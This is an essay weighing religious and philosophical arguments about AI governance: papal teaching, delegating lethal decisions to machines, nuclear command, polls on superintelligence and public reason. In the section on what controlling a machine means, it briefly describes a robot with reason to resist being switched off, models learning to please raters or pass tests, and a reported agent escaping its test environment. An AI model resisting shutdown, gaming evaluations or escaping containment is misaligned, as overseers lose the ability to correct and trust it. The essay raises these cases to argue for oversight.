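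The claim does not show that every limit leads to such an authority. States agreed to ban biological weapons and to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they remained separate states. Thiel defines the Antichrist as someone who aspires to dominate the world, so a company or government that raced to be the only owner of a superintelligence would also be a plausible candidate. According to First Things' *When Envy Turns Apocalyptic*, Thiel sees the modern world as caught between runaway innovation and the fantasy of freezing science in place. Someone who fears both has a reason to prefer narrow limits that people can revoke.

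Thiel and Wolfe rely heavily on a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov. In Lichtenberg's retelling, the Antichrist is a ruler and gifted humanitarian who wins over most Christians by offering each church what it has always wanted. An old monk named John then asks the Antichrist what he believes about Christ, and he cannot answer. His offence is taking Christ's place, which is a form of idolatry. A safety regulator would commit the same offence only by claiming the same kind of devotion.

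Subsidiarity, which favors local decisions, is a further protection against the world state that Thiel fears. The Joint Statement does not propose such a state, but it also does not specify who would enforce its red line, so Thiel can still reasonably ask how much power the enforcer would need.

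## Moral responsibility and human control

Many religious leaders worry about power passing to something that nobody can blame, whereas the world authority Thiel fears would at least consist of people its victims could blame. These leaders argue that some decisions are so grave that whoever makes them must be able to judge good and evil and answer for the result. They say a machine can do neither, so people may not hand such decisions to machines. Some go further and conclude that nobody should build a system that would take these decisions away from humans.

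Leo XIV writes in paragraph 99 of *Magnifica Humanitas* that AI systems have no body, feel no joy or pain and do not mature through relationships. He says they lack a moral conscience because they "do not judge good and evil" or "bear responsibility for consequences". In paragraphs 102, 103 and 105 he holds that grave decisions must therefore stay with people. Engadget's *Pope Leo calls for AI to serve humanity and not concentrate power* quotes paragraph 99 at length.

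### Judging and answering

When a judge sends a man to prison for twenty years, he can ask for her reasons and appeal. The state can imprison her if she took a bribe, and even if she was honest, she may lie awake wondering whether she was right. If a program passes the sentence, nobody has weighed the twenty years and nobody will be ashamed if they were a mistake, though the man can still appeal and the company that sold the program can still pay damages.

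In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible if an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers did not intend it, the commander could not have predicted it, and punishing the weapon would be pointless. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

*Fraternity in the age of AI* tries to close this gap by declaring that only humans have moral and legal agency. It assigns liability to "developers, vendors, companies, deployers, users, institutes, and governments". If some person is always answerable for what a machine does, the case against delegation rests only on the need for judgment. Naming seven liable parties also makes it easier for each to blame the others. A court can divide compensation among them but may never establish which of them decided that a particular person should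 die.

What counts as handing over a decision is also less clear than it seems. An implanted defibrillator monitors a patient's heart and delivers a shock without human approval, and it can kill the patient by acting wrongly or by failing to act. The appeal says that AI must never make life-or-death decisions, including in healthcare. Taken literally, this rule would forbid a defibrillator that used AI, even though the patient would die before a cardiologist could decide whether to deliver a shock.

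They could reply that the cardiologist made the decision when she implanted the device and chose its settings, with the patient's consent and a good idea of what the device would encounter. This seems right. People delegate a decision, in the relevant sense, when they leave a machine to make a judgment they could not have made in advance.

### From delegating to building

A rule against handing decisions over to AI limits how it is used. A legislature that forbids a court from letting a language model decide criminal sentences has no reason to ban the model itself, which the court may have bought to summarise documents.

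The argument against delegating a decision to a system extends more readily to building the system when it has only one function. The United States Conference of Catholic Bishops' *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026) describes weapons that identify, locate and kill people without an operator's intervention. An engineer who builds such a weapon with no way for an operator to approve a target has already decided that the weapon will choose its targets, and every army that uses it will be delegating that choice. Leo therefore demands rigorous ethical constraints on "the development and use of AI in warfare". David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, quotes the passage in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope’s Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*.

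A superintelligence might take decisions nobody had delegated to it. A rule against delegating would then apply only when the developers chose to build the system. A man who lets a tiger loose in a street does not delegate to it the choice of whom to attack, but he is responsible for the attacks. Likewise, developers who built a machine they could not control would be responsible for everything it did afterwards, while having no say in it. This is a good argument against building the machine, but it depends on the factual premise that they could not control it.

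Even if a system were perfectly controllable, people might keep the formal power to decide but stop using that power because the machine's advice was usually better. This danger is a weaker argument for a ban on building such systems, because a law requiring officials to give their own reasons might help prevent it.

### Tool, servant and master

*Fraternity in the age of AI* and an essay by Paolo Benanti both extend their argument from delegating to AI to building it. Their wording is often similar, and Benanti was with the group in the Vatican when it wrote the appeal, according to LeggeZero. *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility*, a copy of the text with a list of its drafters, identifies him as scientific coordinator.

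The appeal says that AI must be "a tool, not an authority". It calls it morally unacceptable to build "uncontrollable systems" or to "over-delegate" decisions, and it urges governments to prohibit both by law. It concludes that nobody should be allowed to develop superintelligence before there is scientific consensus and public consent. That conclusion follows only if superintelligence is presumed uncontrollable until shown otherwise. The appeal also does not explain how much delegation is too much, although "over-delegate" implies that some is acceptable.

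The declarations call for a binding international treaty that sets red lines, and for an independent institution with the power to enforce them. They also call on governments to require independent testing before anyone deploys a system, and never to grant AI legal personhood. The last demand has a practical reason that doesn't depend on any view of what machines are. If a company could register its trading program as a legal person, it might make the program liable for damages instead of itself.

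In his essay in Transformer, Benanti writes that AI must be something that "remains a tool and never becomes a master". He too wants binding treaties and red lines with independent oversight, and he adds depriving a person of liberty to the decisions that must remain a human responsibility. On superintelligence he is slightly more permissive than the appeal, perhaps unintentionally. He asks for a consensus that advanced AI "can be built safely and controllably", whereas the appeal's drafters wanted one that it "will be". A laboratory that knew how to build safely but skipped the expensive safeguards would meet only Benanti's condition.

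Benanti ends by hoping that machines will "remain our servants", but a servant, unlike a tool, can become a master. The Frankish kings of the seventh century left more and more of their government to an official called the mayor of the palace, until their own role was largely ceremonial. In 751 one of these mayors, Pepin, deposed the last king of the line with the Pope's approval. No single act of delegation had cost the kings their power, so a ban on "over-delegating" would have been hard to apply to any of those acts.

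### What it means to control a machine

These texts all rely on the word "control", which can mean several things. One is approval, where a person authorises each act, as when a pharmacist signs for every prescription before a machine dispenses it. Another is the power to stop a system that otherwise runs by itself, as a driving instructor can stop a learner's car with a second brake pedal. Military writers describe a person who approves each act as "in the loop" and one who can only intervene as "on the loop".

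The remaining sense of control is alignment, in which the system's goals stay within what people intend. A client who sends a trusted lawyer abroad to negotiate a contract relies on this kind of control, because the client cannot approve every sentence or interrupt the meeting.

According to its abstract, the *Joint Statement on AI Ethics* (Vatican/Rome Summit on AI Ethics, 2025) asks for AI to stay "under responsible human control", but it does not specify which sense of control it means. Each group's needs become clearer from what it wants control to prevent.

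| Text | What its authors ask for | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to President Trump | No smarter-than-human machines "that nobody knows how to control" | Stopping and alignment |
| *Fraternity in the age of AI* | No life-or-death decisions by AI; no uncontrollable systems | Approval for the decisions; stopping and alignment for the systems |
| Joint Statement | No superintelligence until people agree it is "controllable" | Stopping and alignment |
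| Statement on Superintelligence | Development only if done "safely and controllably" | Stopping and alignment |
| Benanti's essay | No lethal decisions by AI; AI never a master | Approval for the decisions; stopping and alignment for the systems |
| *Magnifica Humanitas* 198–200 | Human control over lethal force | Approval |
| Rome Declaration | A human decision to launch; means to halt self-improving AI; AI in line with humanity's interests | Approval, stopping and alignment, for different systems |

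Armies and hospitals can already require human approval of a system's decisions if they are willing to work more slowly. They can usually stop a system too, if they notice in time that something is wrong. With a superintelligent system, both approval and the ability to stop it would depend on alignment. A chemist who approves a drug design that no chemist can understand is trusting the system that produced it. The power to stop the system is worth little if the system can prevent its operators from using that power, and it may have a reason to. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. Even without a fear of death, the robot would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off.

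Nobody yet knows how to align such a system reliably. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, but raters may prefer a confident falsehood to an honest doubt, so a model can learn to give answers they like rather than true ones. Good test results may then mean that the model has the goals its developers wanted, or only that it has learned to pass tests. Researchers can interpret some of what happens inside a model, but cannot yet identify its goals with confidence. Testers also become less able to tell good work from bad as systems surpass them.

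"Pacing the Frontier", the developers' statement of July 2026, warned that automating research could speed up AI "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", as the Arms Control Association reports. The same month, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and gained access to outside systems. Nikita Gryazin, in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), concluded that assurances about how a model will behave are not enough. He wants layers of barriers to keep AI tools away from data and functions outside their role. Engineers can build these barriers without first solving alignment, but barriers can fail, as the OpenAI test environment did.

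### Killing

Leo makes his most specific demands in the chapter five section "Weapons and artificial intelligence". In paragraph 198 he writes that moral judgment involves conscience, responsibility and "the recognition of the other as a person". He therefore forbids people to entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes his requirement that lethal force stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control", and notes that the Church had long held this position. This is stricter than the "oversight or review" that the evangelical signers of 2019 required. His concern also extends beyond soldiers. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope applauds institute’s attention to AI*, he has since warned a body of experts on public administration against entrusting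 decisions about life to machines.

The word "irreversible" is broad. Navies have for decades used guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a missile may hit the ship before a sailor has understood the warning. Destroying a missile is irreversible, but it need not kill anybody, and Leo presumably does not object to it. The International Committee of the Red Cross draws a more exact line, calling for a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target humans, and restrict the development and use of the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Even that line is not always easy to follow. In 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members.

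Leo also writes that any technology that allows attacks "without seeing the face of human beings" makes people more willing to fight. This may well be true, but the crews who bombed cities in the 1940s did not see faces either. If the argument is sound, it is a reason to object to most modern warfare, which Leo might accept, but it gives no special reason to object to AI.

Ukraine is a harder case for Leo. Scheffer points out that the country has made great advances in autonomous weapons while defending itself against invasion, and that few people would deny them to a nation fighting for survival. Leo also accepts "self-defense in the strictest sense". Ukrainian engineers have turned to autonomy partly because Russian jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. If a pilot picks out a tank on her screen and the drone completes the last kilometre without her, she has judged the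 target herself and delegated only the flying. If she instead sends the drone to search a valley for anything that looks like a tank, she doesn't know who will die, and Leo's rule forbids it even though her cause is just.

At the launch of the encyclical, Leo said that some autonomous weapons had advanced "practically beyond any human reach to govern them", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Pope, urging AI regulation, warns some weapons now beyond human control* (2026). If he meant that nobody can call back a drone that has lost its radio link, he was right about some drones. But people still decide where and when to launch them, and can be held responsible for those decisions.

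International law does not yet contain the rule he wants. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of government experts two years to develop a binding or non-binding instrument on autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

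### A hundred recommendations an hour

In a hypothetical war, a program combines phone records, drone footage and informants' reports to recommend people for the air force to bomb. It produces a hundred names an hour, and an officer at headquarters must approve or reject each one, which gives him 36 seconds per person. Over an eight-hour shift he sees 800 names. If the program is right 95 times in 100, 40 of those people are not combatants, and he cannot tell from their files which ones they are.

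In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israeli officers had spent about 20 seconds on each target marked by a program called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined each target independently.

The main objection to requiring human control is that the control can be nominal. The imagined army can truthfully claim that a person approved every strike. The officer is present, has the authority to refuse, and can be punished by law, but he has judged hardly anything. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in his position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, because he takes the blame for a system he barely controls.

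But the objection only works against a rule that somebody must press a key. Leo asks for control that is "effective" and "self-aware", and the officer's control is neither. Gryazin's test for nuclear weapons is more practical and also fits here. The people who decide must know when an assessment comes from AI, be able to challenge its assumptions and level of confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. The officer knows where the names come from and may reject them, but in 36 seconds he cannot find out why the program chose a particular man.

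The remedy is to slow the program down. If each file takes ten minutes to examine properly, the officer can deal with six an hour, and the army loses most of the speed it bought the program for. If its generals refuse to accept that, they have chosen the rate and the 40 mistakes a shift that result, and they should answer for those mistakes more than the officer does. The bishops' conference reads paragraph 200 as requiring a "clear chain of responsibility", and that chain should extend up to whoever set the rate.

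### Nuclear command

The participants in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly applied the demand for human control to the gravest decision. The six principles in their declaration cover the arms race, development, use, governance, leadership and nuclear disarmament. In the principle on development, they ask AI companies to publish the principles that guide their models' behaviour and to accept liability if the models depart from them. They also ask for shared means of verification and evaluation, so that governments and companies can jointly slow frontier AI.

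The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly insists that no automated system make the final decision to launch, and it also calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. The treaty would matter more than the rule about the final decision. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve many more and reported it as a false alarm. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov had no power to launch anything, so a rule reserving the final decision for a human being would not have prevented a machine from doing his job. If a machine had done it, the person making the final decision would have had a few minutes to act on a false report.

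Adibuah reports in *Echoing Pope Leo XIV, experts sign Rome declaration* that Cardinal Baldassare Reina, the vicar general of Rome, put the demand more broadly at the signing, saying that no machine can be "at the center of decisions" on which humanity's survival depends. His wording would apply to Petrov's job as well as the leader's, but it might also rule out useful warning systems that no single person could replace. The word "reckless" is looser, since every government will consider its own use of AI careful.

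States have agreed on less than this. In November 2024 the leaders of the United States and China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Gryazin notes that they did not say how this would work. Participants in the assembly also found this hard to specify. They repeatedly discussed how to define "meaningful human control", according to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*, an account by one of the organising partners.

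Several of the measures the assembly did agree on concern missiles more than software. It wants nuclear states to lower alert levels, allow more time for decisions and give up launch-on-warning, the practice of firing before an enemy's missiles land. It also wants regular reviews of whether anyone could use AI to manipulate nuclear forces. A leader with six minutes to decide probably can't question a machine's output as she could with an hour, however good the rule about who gives the order. Even with an hour, her approval would not make the launch right, and the assembly also called for the elimination of nuclear weapons.

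### If the machine makes fewer mistakes

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could obey the laws of war better than soldiers because they do not panic or want revenge. If trials showed that soldiers killed five civilians in every hundred strikes and a machine killed two, insisting on human judgment would seem to sacrifice three people for a principle, and most civilians would surely rather face the machine.

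One reason to distrust the figures is that an enemy will look for ways to fool the program that the trials may not have anticipated. Another is that an army may install the same fault in ten thousand drones, whereas a soldier's comrades do not all make the same mistake he does. These are doubts about the evidence, and better evidence could remove them.

A defender of human judgment can also point out that, under this argument, machines may not decide to kill but may hold fire. An army could require the soldier and the program to agree before anyone shoots. This would prevent many of the mistakes that each would make alone, though it would let some enemies escape. The arrangement doesn't work in a hospital, where withholding treatment can kill a patient as surely as giving the wrong one. If a program detected sepsis much better than doctors did, a doctor who kept overruling it would be hard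 to defend. She could nearly always follow it and answer for having trusted it, but then she would keep her responsibility while using little of her own judgment. Defenders of the argument from responsibility should therefore admit that, where a machine's superiority is well established, insisting on human judgment will lead to deaths that the machine could have prevented.

### If the machine understands after all

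In paragraph 99, Leo also writes that AI systems "do not understand what they produce". Many researchers agree, but others, including Geoffrey Hinton, do not, and no accepted test would settle the question. Benanti conjectures that subjective experience is probably not "Turing-computable", meaning that no step-by-step procedure on a computer could produce it. One reader of his essay replied that even if humans have souls and machines do not, nobody knows exactly what souls do, so the belief cannot show what AI will be unable to do. The reader is right, and the danger does not depend on whether AI understands what it produces, since a virus can kill millions without understanding anything.

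The argument from responsibility partly holds even without the claim that machines cannot judge. Suppose that in 2050 a machine weighs reasons as carefully as the best judges do. It might still be unable to answer for what it decides. Its owners could copy, reset or delete it, so a prison sentence would mean very little. If it apologised to a man it had wrongly convicted, he could not tell whether it was sorry. The rule that AI systems must remain legal objects would also still apply, because it is a decision about the law and does not depend on what the machines are like inside.

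This version should persuade more people than Leo's, but the limit it supports is less secure, because lawyers and engineers might one day find ways to hold a machine to account. Leo seems to think that machines lack a conscience by nature. This version also makes the word "servant" much harder to defend. Another reader accused Benanti of condemning future minds to "eternal slavery" without investigating what they are. If Leo is right, there is nobody to enslave, but people who set his claim aside for the sake of agreement cannot use it to answer this charge.

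A further reason against letting an AI system judge defendants is that it has no authority to do so until people appoint it. A stranger who walks into a courtroom may not sentence the defendant for the same reason, however good her judgment. A government or company that appointed an AI system as a judge would need the authority to act for everyone the system would judge.

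## The common good and the consent of the public

A company that trains a widely used AI system can gain power over millions of people without asking any of them. Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* discusses who controls computing power and data (paragraphs 95, 96 and 108) and holds that aligning AI with human values is not enough if a few people choose the values (paragraph 107). The Joint Statement and FLI's statement go further and make the public's approval a condition for building superintelligence at all.

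### Five tests of the public interest

AI companies and their critics both claim to serve the public interest. Catholic social doctrine makes this claim easier to check because it divides the public interest into principles that can count against a particular plan. Suppose one company owns most of a country's computing power, and the public hospitals offer to sell it their patients' records. With those records, the company could train a better diagnostic program than anyone else.

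The common good consists of conditions that everybody needs. Judging the deal by this standard means considering the people who lose by it, and their losses cannot be offset by other people's gains. If rural clinics closed because they could not afford the program, an economist might set that loss against the company's profits and find a net gain. But villagers without a clinic would still lack something everybody needs, however rich the country became.

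The universal destination of goods is the teaching that God meant the earth's goods for everyone. Catholics may own property, but John Paul II said it carries a "social mortgage". Patients and taxpayers produced the records, so the company would owe them something in return, perhaps the use of the program at cost. Computing power differs from data because a chip that is working for one laboratory cannot work for another, whereas the hospitals can hand over copies of the records and keep the originals. A government might therefore make the company reserve some computing time for universities.

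Subsidiarity protects a doctor's power to reject the program's advice and a hospital's power to change suppliers, though the power to change suppliers is of little use if nobody else has enough chips to train a rival program. But subsidiarity also requires larger bodies to help with what smaller ones cannot manage, and no hospital can inspect an advanced model by itself. Even a national government might be too small to manage superintelligence, so the principle can support international inspection as well as local choice.

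John Paul II described solidarity as a firm determination to work for the good of all, rather than a vague feeling of pity. Solidarity in this sense would oblige well-off patients in the capital, who gain most from the program, to help pay for the villagers' access.

Each of these bargains might be fair on its own. Every hospital might get a good price and every patient might sign a consent form, yet once all the hospitals had sold their data, one company could dictate terms to the country's health service. Pius XI made the term "social justice" central to the doctrine in 1931, and it applies to such arrangements. The economist Friedrich Hayek objected in 1976 that nobody designs the outcome of a market, so calling it unjust makes no sense. His objection is weaker where a few firms own the chips and a legislature could change the rules for how they buy data.

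The principles can conflict. The universal destination of goods favours giving everyone access to a powerful model, but if the model could help someone design a virus, wide access would threaten the common good. The principles also don't forbid any particular kind of machine. A superintelligence that many nations owned and governed together might satisfy all five, so the principles support limits on ownership more readily than a limit on building.

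### Who chooses the values

Leo's argument in paragraph 107 would apply even to a company whose engineers had solved alignment, because an aligned system pursues the values somebody gave it, whoever that was. Fifty million people might ask the same assistant what to do about a dying parent. The company can train it to stress the parent's wishes, the duty to preserve life or the family's ability to cope. Thoughtful people defend each of these, and a small change of emphasis could affect thousands of deaths. If six employees settle the emphasis in a meeting, the families have no part in the decision, even if the assistant is perfectly aligned.

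This complaint stands even if the six employees choose well. People ruled by a wise king may agree with all his laws and still object that he can change them without asking.

A developer could rightly reply that somebody has to write the instructions and that a referendum on every sentence would be absurd. A few people also draft a country's laws, but they publish the draft, legislators can amend it, and voters can dismiss the legislators. A company that published its system's principles and consulted outsiders, including clergy, would do part of this, but it could still ignore their advice.

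Another reply is to let users choose. A Catholic hospice and a secular one could each set the assistant to follow its own ethics, which is roughly what subsidiarity recommends. This works as long as the effects fall on the people who made the choice, but not when a user wants help with a poison. It also would not work for a superintelligence that ran an economy, because everyone would have to live with the same settings.

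Wide participation is also risky, because a majority can choose worse values than a small group would. If most people in a country despised a minority, an assistant trained on majority opinion would insult that minority. Leo's doctrine guards against this, because he does not think equal dignity is open to a vote. Paragraph 107 is therefore most convincing as a demand that people take part in choosing the values, within limits they may not vote to remove.

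The argument may or may not apply to the decision to build an AI system, depending on how late developers can change the system's values. They can retrain a chatbot after complaints. But if they could not safely alter a superintelligence once it was running, the public would have to agree on its values before anyone built it.

### What the polls asked

Along with its statement, FLI published a poll by Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, by text message and through an online panel, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents first read a description of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that supporters expected enormous benefits, critics warned of extreme risks, and many researchers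 thought such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks.

Sixty-four percent of respondents wanted superhuman AI either never or only after confirmation that it was safe and controllable, and the pollsters classed them as "not bought in". Sixteen percent were "bought in", meaning they would leave development to normal business processes or wanted it as quickly as possible, and another 16 percent were "ambiguous".

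According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), only 5 percent wanted development "as quickly as possible". In the press release by Hardin, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, took this to mean that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because his 95 percent includes everyone who would leave the matter to normal business processes, and companies that follow those processes often race.

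If scientists proved superintelligence safe, the 34 percent of poll respondents who wanted confirmation first could join the 16 percent who were already willing, which would make half the country. Half may not count as "strong public buy-in", so FLI's second condition might keep the prohibition in force long after developers had met the first.

Many respondents supported more than one policy. FLI reports that 73 percent favoured slow, heavily regulated development and 64 percent an immediate pause. But regulating AI like software was also among the three most popular approaches in Bryson Gillette's results. Of the people who knew most about what AI can already do, 72 percent were not convinced, against 49 percent of those who knew least, so ignorance does not explain the caution. Among people who worked on AI, however, 52 percent supported unrestricted development.

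Polls with other sponsors had similar results. Gallup found that 9 percent wanted the government to put speed ahead of safety rules, close to FLI's 5 percent. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach, though they disagreed on who should regulate.

Five polls from 2026 show how much people's answers depend on the choice they are given. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports one, and the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports another, of 1,007 likely voters. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) covers a survey for Politico, The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers one by Reuters and Ipsos, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll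 finds* (2026) covers one by the Associated Press and NORC.

| Poll | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | AI is advancing too quickly, at about the right pace or too slowly | 63, 19 and 2 percent |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Agree or disagree that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show control | 82 and 8 percent |
| AI Policy Institute, June | A temporary ban on more powerful systems, or no regulation | 63 and 17 percent |
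| AI Policy Institute, June | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21 and 66 percent |
| Politico, September | Pause AI development, or continue | 48 and 31 percent |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | Slowing AI down would be good, or bad | 55 and 13 percent |
| AP-NORC, October | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slowly | 64, 27 and 8 percent |

Support for the temporary ban fell from 63 to 21 percent when respondents could choose mandatory standards instead. The AI Policy Institute concludes that respondents were rejecting unregulated AI more than they were calling for prohibition, which seems right. The ban in its question covered every system more powerful than today's until research proved such systems safe, so it was broader than the one in the declarations. Even so, a pollster could show that the public supported or opposed a ban by choosing which alternative to offer.

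In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. About eight days earlier that month, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) had reported strong support for a bill that would also ban superintelligence. Both can be true if people distinguish superintelligence from the rest of AI. But many may not have considered this distinction, since Public First found that 44 percent of Americans did not know that leading laboratories were trying to create superintelligence. Only 23 percent thought that trying to create it was a good idea.

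There is little evidence about believers in particular. Bryson Gillette's profiles of the people for and against superhuman AI describe their age, sex, race and politics, but not their religion. In another poll described by the Future of Life Institute, more than a quarter of Jewish respondents were unsure whether they supported regulating AI, compared with 15 percent of all respondents. This finding concerns uncertainty about regulation in general, so it does not show whether Jews agree with the rabbis who signed the Joint Statement.

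### Which public, and for how long

All these polls are American. About one person in 25 lives in the United States, and a superintelligence as dangerous as the signers fear would endanger everyone else too. The Joint Statement refers to "the broader public" without naming a country. If that means humanity, no institution can collect its approval, but if it means only the citizens of the country where the laboratory is, a small state could license a machine that put its neighbours at risk.

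The common good also includes the interests of children and people not yet born, who cannot vote. Somebody would have to represent those interests and not gamble with them, as a trustee must for a child who inherits property.

Polls record answers that people give without preparation, and governments have better methods for a decision of this size. Before Ireland voted on abortion in 2018, an assembly of 99 citizens chosen largely at random spent several weekends hearing experts and advocates, and then made recommendations. An assembly on superintelligence could learn what the technology was for, who would own it and what scientists still disagreed about. Its members could also choose among several policies, so that a dislike of one option would not be mistaken for approval of another.

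Campaigners would try to influence any such vote. FLI spent $8 million on advertisements in five American states in 2026, according to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), and the AI companies could easily spend more. A laboratory could also use an advanced model to write advertisements in favour of approving that model's successor.

Consent normally includes the right to change one's mind. A volunteer in a medical trial, for example, can leave at any time. The public could withdraw its consent to superintelligence only if somebody could still switch it off. That may be why 86 percent of voters surveyed by the AI Policy Institute said the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Without one, a single vote would bind even people who were too young to take part in it.

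None of the declarations states whether approval could lapse. A legislature could approve one stage at a time and require a new vote before the next. This would suit a technology that improves in steps, provided the legislature could still refuse at the last step. Approval that lapsed whenever public support fell in the polls would make long projects, such as building a power station, impossible.

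### When the majority is wrong

Some of the declarations make public approval a condition for building superintelligence, which is surprising because Jews and Christians have strong reasons to distrust majorities. Exodus tells the Israelites not to follow a multitude to do evil. John Paul II wrote in 1995 that democracy is a means and cannot replace morality. When about two-thirds of Irish voters chose to remove the constitutional ban on abortion, after a citizens' assembly had deliberated, the bishops still held that abortion was wrong.

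Jewish law gives majorities more authority than that verse suggests. In a story from the Talmud, Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with his colleagues about whether an oven is ritually pure. A voice from heaven says he is right. Rabbi Joshua answers that the Torah "is not in heaven", and the majority prevails. The rabbis justify majority rule with another part of the same verse. But they were trained judges interpreting a law they all accepted, which is very different from a public stating what it wants.

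Public approval is best treated as necessary but not sufficient. A surgeon needs the patient's consent, but consent does not make a useless operation good. The Joint Statement's three conditions follow the same principle, since people must agree that superintelligence is safe, controllable and wanted. Majority support for an unsafe machine would meet only the last condition.

In a similar case in the Bible, the Israelites ask Samuel for a king. He warns them that a king will take their sons for his army, their best fields and a tenth of their grain, but they insist. God tells Samuel to give them a king, although he regards the request as a rejection of himself. The people got a king because they chose one after a fair warning, but their choice did not make them right to want one.

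A critic can still ask why public approval should be necessary. If the machine were safe and would cure cancer, a majority that mistakenly rejected it could cause patients to die. The signers could reply that the builders must ask for the public's consent because the project would change everyone's life and expose everyone to any remaining risk. This is a good reply for a machine that would manage governments and armies, but it is less convincing for one that would only design drugs, since hardly anyone thinks a drug company needs a referendum.

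The comparison with surgery is also flawed because the patient consents for herself, while 70 percent of voters cannot consent on behalf of the other 30. Legislatures impose risks on dissenters all the time, such as when they approve an airport, and people accept this because the legislature has authority and respects certain rights. Public approval of superintelligence would likewise be authorisation, not consent in the surgeon's sense. The 30 percent would depend on the other two conditions for protection, which is another reason not to let a vote override those conditions.

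### Religious reasons for laws that bind everyone

A law based on the declarations would bind atheists as well as believers. Many philosophers think it wrong to coerce people for reasons they could not be expected to accept. John Rawls developed this idea of public reason. Under the proviso he added in 1997, citizens may bring religious arguments into political debate at any time if they also offer, in due course, sufficient reasons that do not depend on a religion. He applied public reason to fundamental questions of justice and the constitution, and mainly to judges, officials and candidates. He did not want to restrict sermons, and he thought Martin Luther King had met the proviso.

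Jürgen Habermas thought that this asked too much of ordinary believers, some of whom cannot divide their convictions into a religious part and a public part. In a 2006 essay he argued that they should be free to speak in religious terms in newspapers, meetings and churches, and that these terms need translating into secular language only where the state makes decisions. The speaker of a parliament could strike religious justifications from the official record. Secular citizens would have to help with the translation and accept that they might learn something from it. His earlier example of such a translation, from the belief that humans are made in the image of God to the principle of equal human dignity, suits the declarations well.

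Nicholas Wolterstorff, a Protestant philosopher, rejected such restraints. He argued in 1997 that many believers think God requires them to base their political decisions on their faith, so a rule against doing so would limit their free exercise of religion. He also doubted that anyone had found principles that all reasonable people share. In his view, citizens should listen to one another, use whatever arguments they have, and then vote under a fair constitution that protects everyone's liberties.

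A senator might propose to forbid the training of superintelligence until an independent agency certifies that people can control it. She might tell a congregation in her home state that every human being bears God's image, and argue in the Senate that an uncontrollable machine could kill her constituents. Her Senate argument satisfies Rawls's proviso, and Habermas would not object to it. Wolterstorff would let her make the religious argument in the Senate too.

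So the three philosophers disagree more about how she should argue for her bill than about the bill itself. The conditional prohibitions in the 2025 declarations rest on danger and public approval, and an atheist can understand both. Other religious claims are harder to justify in secular terms. The Joint Statement's signers refuse to worship AI, but a law against worshipping it would violate the religious freedom of anyone who joined a church like Anthony Levandowski's, and Wolterstorff's constitution would also forbid it. The evangelical signers' claim that no machine can ever have the worth of a human being would also need non-religious support before a legislature relied on it.

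Wolterstorff is right that secular premises can be disputed too. People who want AI to succeed humanity do not accept that human survival matters most, and nobody thinks the law must satisfy them before it forbids mass killing. But a believer who can give a secular reason has a practical motive to do so, because a senator who quoted only Genesis would lose votes that the argument about safety could win. In an April 2026 survey of 3,592 adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found sharp partisan divisions over how far religion's influence should go.

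Translation can leave out some of the senator's reasons. If her bill rests only on the danger, it lapses once engineers remove the danger, even if she and her church still have doubts about what the machine would do to human life.

### A coalition with different reasons

Rawls hoped for an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different beliefs support the same principles, each for their own reasons. The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 is a fairly good example. According to AFP, it contains 34 principles under five headings: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrations of power, protecting the human experience, human agency and liberty, and the accountability of companies. Its signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the progressive group Public Citizen, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association.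 Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader endorsed it.

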